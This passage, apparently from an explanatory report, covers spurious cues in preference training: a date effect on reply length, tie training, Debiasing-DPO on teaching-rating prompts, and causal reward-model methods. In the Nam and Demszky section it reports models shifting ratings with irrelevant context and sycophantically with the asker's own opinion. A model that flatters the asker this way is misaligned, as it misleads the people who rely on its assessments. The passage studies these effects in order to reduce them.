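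Both the total reversal rate and its difference from the rate in step 5 matter. If 10% of rankings reverse, the winner depends on the date for one question in ten, even though the average moves by only two points. The difference shows how much of this is specific to December. If 8% of rankings also reverse between two dates in June, most of the effect is a general sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

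People are also inconsistent, and without a baseline their inconsistency would look like an effect of the date. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings that the same people gave to prompts with equivalent meanings. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point harmfulness scale. In another data set, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A user who sees both versions of a question on the same day may also remember the first answer and repeat it, hiding a real effect. The company should therefore leave a few weeks between the versions, or show them to different people and accept more noise.

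Because of this noise, comparing the model with people takes more questions. Suppose 20% of people's choices reverse between the two dates, with no net change. The company would then need about 5,900 questions, three times as many as for the model alone, to show with the same power as before that the model's two-point shift differs from people's shift of zero. It would be cheaper to test the model first and recruit people only if the model's rankings shift.

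If the model's preferences shift with the date and people's do not, the model is relying on the date in a way that people's preferences don't support. If both shift, people's preferences do depend on the date, contrary to the invariance assumption in the theory of spurious cues, and the company still has to find out whether people endorse that shift. If neither shifts, the model may be ignoring all dates, which the company could check with a few dozen questions for which the date should matter, such as what to plant this week.

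### Deciding that a cue is not a reason

Counting reversed choices cannot settle whether people ought to want a difference. Testers should ask the people whom the model's behaviour affects. For the December habit, these are the assistant's users, and for a cue such as dialect, they should include speakers of that dialect. Testers should show them concrete examples, such as the model's two answers to a mortgage question, one for each date, so they can judge the actual difference. If asked only "Should the date matter?", people are likely to say no quickly.

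Choice blindness is a reason not to rely on people's first yes. If a survey states that the user prefers shorter replies in December and most people agree, they may be agreeing with whatever statement they are shown. Giving a random half of the respondents the opposite statement would reveal this, because people with a settled view should accept one statement and reject the other. Asking after all the choices have been made also helps, because people can come to like an option more after being told that they chose it, as Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*.

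Even careful raters will give different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same questions again would not reveal the disagreement. Clearer instructions can get raters to read a word the same way, but they will still differ if they want different things. Kantharuban and colleagues found a similar difficulty in recommendations, where some users want a model to consider race and others do not.

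Some users may well want shorter replies in December because they are busy. If a third of users say so and the rest object, a majority vote would impose one group's wishes on the other. The assistant could not infer a user's group from the date, but it could from a reply-length setting.

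## Training methods that reduce reliance on irrelevant cues

Ties, or pairs of equally good replies, can be used to train a model as well as test it. In tie training, Moya and colleagues add ties to the ordinary comparisons and choose the winner of each at random. Nothing about the replies predicts the winner, so a model that favours one side because of an irrelevant feature does worse on these pairs than a model with no preference. The method works with the usual DPO loss.

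### How ties weaken a cue

If a model scores the first reply of a tie $m$ points above the second, its average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. The two replies have the same relevant features, so $m$ depends only on the weights of the spurious ones. Training on the tie shrinks those weights and puts no direct pressure on the others. An ordinary penalty on large weights would shrink both kinds.

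The effect on the learned weights follows from the same two averages as before. Because the winners are random, the ties' average feature difference is zero. Their matrix $\Sigma^{\text{tie}}$ has nonzero entries only between spurious features. If ordinary comparisons make up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the weights satisfy

$$\big(\alpha\Sigma+(1-\alpha)\Sigma^{\text{tie}}\big)\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

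Take the invented raters who were swayed by formality, whose data gave accuracy and formality a weight of 0.44 each. Suppose the developer adds one tie for every ordinary comparison, with two equally accurate replies of which one is more formal. With $\beta=1$, the equations become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&2\end{pmatrix}\tilde\theta=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only change is replacing the 1 with a 2. Formality's weight falls to 0.12 and accuracy's rises to 0.71. Accuracy gains weight because the more formal reply is also the more accurate one in 90% of pairs, so accuracy can explain most of the choices that formality used to explain. For the raters who were indifferent to formality, the same ties leave the weights at 0.8 for accuracy and 0 for formality.

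Ties work less well when the model has no relevant feature to use instead. In the December example, adding one tie per comparison lowers the short reply's share of December wins from 70% to 60%. The weight of the date effect falls by only about half, from 0.85 to 0.41. The ties also need dates from the whole year, or they would not test the link between date and length.

Real pairs are rarely exact ties. If the replies in the formality ties also differed a little in accuracy, with a variance of 0.1, the weights would be 0.62 and 0.15 instead of 0.71 and 0.12. Small errors in matching the replies therefore make the method somewhat less accurate but still useful. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

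### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on their hotel data, where irrelevant details such as the building's age correlate with quality. They trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs. To make each tie, they paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the best possible irrelevant details and the other the worst, and picked the winner at random. Ties made up 30% of the training data.

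The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last row, the slightly better hotel of each tie always had the better irrelevant details.

| Training data | Details as in training | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With ties, details assigned at random | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| With ties, details matching quality | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |

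Adding ties to the training data raised accuracy on reversed pairs by more than 22 points without lowering it on ordinary pairs. The first ties added helped most. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 11 points, and increasing their share to 50% raised it by another 11.

The model still used the irrelevant details, since it lost almost 10 points when they were unrelated to quality. It did better when they were reversed, possibly because reversed details still depend on quality. Two similar hotels then have similar details, and the small weight the model still gave them rarely changes its choice. Unrelated details can differ greatly between two similar hotels, so the same weight can change the choice more often.

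The researchers could build these ties because they had invented the hotels and knew exactly what made one better. For real data, they suggest editing a known cue directly, or varying likely cues such as length and tone while keeping the content the same. If developers don't suspect a particular cue, they could combine replies and prompts from different conversations. The researchers have not tested any of these methods on natural preference data.

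### Choosing which ties to use

Good ties take work to make, and training on many of them changes nothing because the model already scores both replies equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a first model on the ordinary comparisons, use it to score a pool of ties, and keep the ties with the largest score gaps. They then train a new model from scratch on the comparisons and the selected ties.

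The rule for selecting ties was tested on the hotel task and on a second task with emojis, in which the safer reply in each pair always won. The safer reply usually contained more copies of an emoji during training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties selected by the rule, accuracy on reversed pairs was 92.1% for hotels, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random. For emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the selected set approached the whole pool.

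A rule that takes more compute estimates how much each tie would reduce the mean squared score gap on a separate set of ties. It did about as well as the simple rule on hotels and worse on emojis. In a linear model, which allows the effect of each tie to be calculated exactly, some ties made the model rely more on irrelevant features. Ties with large score gaps are useful on average, but the size of the gap does not identify the harmful ones.

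Selecting ties by score gap is risky outside such controlled tasks. A model may score two replies very differently because one is better and somebody mistook the pair for a tie. Selecting for large gaps would favour these mistaken ties, and random labels would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. The hotel and emoji ties largely avoided this because the researchers made them by changing only the irrelevant part of the winning option. Developers who find ties in other ways should have people check the selected ones.

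### Irrelevant facts about a teacher

Tie training changes the replies and keeps the prompt fixed. *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) deals with irrelevant information in the prompt itself. Nam and Demszky asked seven models to rate teaching from transcripts of American mathematics lessons that experts had already scored. They then added a sentence about the teacher or the person asking, in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and measured how much the average rating differed between the two.

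A teacher's qualifications may well affect how a lesson goes, but the transcript already shows how it went, so its rating should not depend on who taught the lesson. Repeating the request without any added sentence changed the average rating by at most 0.05 points.

Facts about the teacher moved ratings by up to 1.48 points on a 7-point scale, with the largest shift in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite when the teacher's formal education changed. The person asking sometimes had a larger effect. GPT-5 rated instructional support 2.82 points higher when that person gave a high rating of their own rather than a low one. Ratings of student engagement moved least, as one would expect when the added information is about the teacher. The commercial models agreed with the experts more than the small open models did, but were often more sensitive to the added sentences.

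Changing the prompt did not stop irrelevant details from affecting GPT-5's ratings. An instruction to consider only relevant information raised the effect of the teacher's experience on the classroom management rating from 0.37 to 0.45 points. Asking GPT-5 to reason first lowered that effect to 0.27 points, but raised the effect of being told that the person asking was the teacher from 0.36 to 0.49. Its reasoning focused on the teacher's strengths after a favourable sentence and on the weaknesses after an unfavourable one.

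Nam and Demszky's method, Debiasing-DPO, makes its training pairs from the model's own reasoning:

1. The model reads the transcript and the question, and writes its reasoning and a rating. This is the preferred reply.
2. The model does the same with the irrelevant sentence added. This is the rejected reply.
3. DPO trains the model on both replies with the irrelevant sentence in the prompt.

The model learns to answer as it would have without the sentence, even when the sentence is present. No human has to choose between the replies. The rating without the sentence may be stable and still wrong, so the method adds a second loss that trains the model to predict the experts' scores.

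The second loss also prevents a failure the researchers saw with ordinary DPO. When they paired the model's biased rating with either the expert's score or the model's own unbiased rating, but left out the reasoning and the second loss, the model in most cases ended up giving every transcript the same rating. A constant rating isn't affected by irrelevant facts, but it is useless. DPO allows it because the loss depends only on how much more likely the preferred reply is than the rejected one, not on whether either fits the transcript.

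The researchers trained four small models on sentences about the teacher's experience and tested them on new sentences. The table shows ratings of instructional support before and after training. The last column is for a cue that was not in the training data.

| Model | Shift from teacher's experience | Rank correlation with experts | Shift from asker's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 1.22 → 0.92 |
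| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.23 | 3.22 → 3.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.22 → 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.21 | 1.32 → 0.50 |

The shift caused by the teacher's experience fell by 84% on average. Nam and Demszky also report a 52% average gain in predictive accuracy, but most of that comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which started close to zero. The other three models improved by 10% to 23%, and all four still agreed only weakly with the experts.

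The training carried over to similar cues. The effect of the teacher's formal education fell by at least two thirds in every model. The training did not reliably carry over to the opinion of the person asking, and in two of the models that opinion mattered more after training than before. Nam and Demszky suggest that facts about experience and education influence models by implying competence, while sycophancy has a different basis. A developer would therefore need training pairs for each broad type of cue.

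The study tested only finished models, so it provides little evidence about where the sensitivity came from. But it shows that preference training can remove a dependence on context, whatever its origin.

### Separating reasons from cues inside a reward model

Several methods try to make the reward model ignore irrelevant features. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list what matters in an answer and build training pairs from the list. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the reward model's internal representation in two and bases the score on one part. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that such a split can succeed under certain conditions.

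| Method | Main assumption | Measure | Standard reward model | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | A language model can name the relevant features | Accuracy on RewardBench | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| *Factored Causal Representation Learning* | Relevant and irrelevant information can be separated | Accuracy lost to a planted opening phrase | 11.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Ng and colleagues | The cue is recorded, or raters share reasons but no cue | Worst accuracy with planted agreement | 47% | 63% |

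The measures differ, so the table can't show which method is best.

Srivastava and colleagues use a list of relevant features, such as factual accuracy, to create two kinds of training pairs. For the first, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one listed feature, and the better version is labeled as preferred. For the second, they attach two answers to an unrelated question, which makes both equally useless, and label the pair a tie. This way, they don't have to name any spurious feature. Accuracy improved most on safety and reasoning and hardly changed on ordinary chat.

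A flexible model could learn from the unrelated questions that style doesn't matter when both answers are off topic, but keep its bias when they are on topic. This doesn't seem to have happened much, since adding such ties to the rewritten pairs made the reward models more robust. For a cue like the date, the unrelated questions would also need dates.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning* splits a reward model's representation into a part that should be relevant to people's choices and a part that should be irrelevant. One network is trained to predict those choices from the irrelevant part, while the rest of the model is trained to make that impossible. A penalty also limits how much information the relevant part can hold. In the test, 80% of winning replies and 20% of losing ones in the training data began with "Sure, here is the response:".

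It isn't obvious why this works. The phrase predicted people's choices, so the opposing network should have moved it from the irrelevant part to the part that sets the score. The limit on information may explain some of the success, because an earlier method that used only such a limit lost 4.0 points. But the training objective doesn't distinguish a cue that reliably predicts choices from a reason for those choices, so the result may not hold for other cues.

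Ng and colleagues address this gap by specifying what else the developer must know. In their first case, the developer has a record of the cue, and the method tries to isolate the information in each text that is statistically independent of it. This works only if the relevant features are themselves independent of the cue. In the doctors' data, accuracy and formality have a correlation of 0.8, so removing everything related to formality would also remove most of the information about accuracy.

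In their second case, nobody has recorded the cue, but many raters have judged the replies. The method treats a feature as relevant if all the raters respond to it. This works if every rater considers every relevant feature and no irrelevant one influences them all. The method can't distinguish a bias that every rater shares, such as a liking for confident prose, from a legitimate reason to prefer a reply. In the December example, both groups of raters respond to length, though in opposite directions, so the method would count length as relevant.

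Their experiments cover only the first case. In the experiment shown in the table, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct replies during training, then made the phrase a less reliable sign of a correct reply in the test. At its lowest point, the standard reward model did slightly worse than random scoring. The new method scored 63%, which was clearly better but far from accurate.

Causal methods for DPO address a related problem, in which something such as the user's objective affects both the prompt and the choice. If a developer has recorded the objective, one standard correction is to give more weight to rare combinations of objective and prompt. Suppose half of all users want blunt answers, and 80% of those users type in lower case, compared with 20% of the others. Giving each user with a rare combination four times the weight of each other user removes the correlation between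 lower case and wanting blunt answers. The weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones. The correction is impossible if the data contain no rare combinations.

### Asking people for their reasons

All of these methods infer reasons from choices or get them from a language model. A developer could also ask the raters for their reasons. Hwang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with a large red cube and a small one, add a stated reason to each preference.

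Asking people for their reasons helps most when their choices reveal little about what they value. In the cube experiment, the larger cube was always red, so comparisons alone could not show whether size or colour mattered. A remark that the robot should take the larger cube would settle it. In the doctors' data, only one pair in ten helps to distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for formality, but a rater can give a reason for every pair.

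Developers can use a rater's reason for preferring a reply to create training data. If the rater chose a reply because it was accurate, a language model can rewrite it in the same style with an added error, and the original should be preferred. The model can also rewrite the reply in a different style with the same accuracy, and the two should be labeled a tie. Both comparisons depend on careful rewriting.

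Choice blindness limits how far developers can trust the reasons raters give. It may help to show raters a list of features and ask for the reason on the same screen as the choice. Even an honest reason can leave out the context. The December raters would correctly say that they chose a reply because it was short. The developer would learn more by asking them whether they would make the same choice for a user in June, or without their instructions.

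### When a correction causes a new problem

Every method needs some outside judgement about which features are irrelevant, and the data can't show when that judgement is wrong. Suppose that doctors do want formal replies, and that the swayed raters' choices reflect this. The comparisons are the same as before, so the ties still cut the weight of formality from 0.44 to 0.12, but now the model loses a preference that users hold. Having a language model make the judgement doesn't solve this problem, because that model may have learned its idea of quality from similar preference data.

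Weakening one cue can strengthen another. Suppose that formal replies often contain Latin terms, with a correlation of 0.6, and that the raters swayed by formality ignore those terms. The model initially gives the terms a weight of zero. If the developer hides formality from the model, the terms become the best available substitute and their weight rises to 0.12. Training on tied pairs that differ only in formality has nearly the same effect, raising the weight to 0.10. If the tied pairs vary formality and Latin terms independently, the weight rises to only 0.04. Tied pairs should therefore vary a group of related cues, including some that currently have no influence.

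*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives a small example of how correcting a language model's training for one irrelevant cue may strengthen another. The study used a reward model called GRM to pick winning and losing replies, then trained Gemma 2 on those picks with DPO. Two ways of correcting GRM's scores for length made the trained model's replies 22% and 6% shorter, but exclamation marks rose from 0.50 per reply to 0.66 and 0.62. The use of bold text fell, however, and the test has only 80 questions, so a handful of replies could account for the rise in exclamation marks. A more targeted correction, which adjusted individual neurons in the reward model, left exclamation marks at 0.49 but shortened replies by only 2%.

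Balancing the data can also go wrong by teaching the model to penalize an irrelevant cue. Formal replies won 66% of the comparisons by the indifferent raters. A developer might mistake this for a bias and reweight the comparisons until formal and informal replies each won half. This removes the mean bias but leaves formality correlated with accuracy. Among the reweighted comparisons, an accurate reply wins 55% of the time when it is the more formal one and 82% of the time when it is the less formal one. Exact logistic regression then gives formality a weight of −0.66, even though these raters had no view on it. For the swayed raters, the weight goes from 0.48 to −0.37, which reverses the bias instead of removing it.

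A safer form of balancing weights pairs by the replies alone, regardless of which one the rater preferred. The developer could give more weight to pairs in which the more accurate reply is the less formal one. For the indifferent raters, formality would keep its correct weight of zero. This would not remove the swayed raters' own taste from their labels, so their data would still need ties.

Training can also teach a model to ignore relevant context. Nam and Demszky suspect that stronger models are more sensitive to irrelevant facts because they are better at using context, which also makes them good at adapting to users. Training a model to ignore irrelevant facts may therefore make it worse at adapting. For example, if a developer applied Debiasing-DPO to a question about a drug dose and treated the patient's age as irrelevant, the model would learn to give a ten-year-old the adult dose.

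Suppose a company copies every comparison in its December data, changes the date on each copy to another month and keeps the same winner. Short replies then win half the time under every date, so the date no longer predicts whether the short reply wins. But if the data include questions about the news, the copies also teach the model to prefer the same answer on any date, even when the correct answer has changed. The company should copy only the comparisons whose winner would be the same on any date. For the rest, it should write pairs in which changing the date makes the other reply win.
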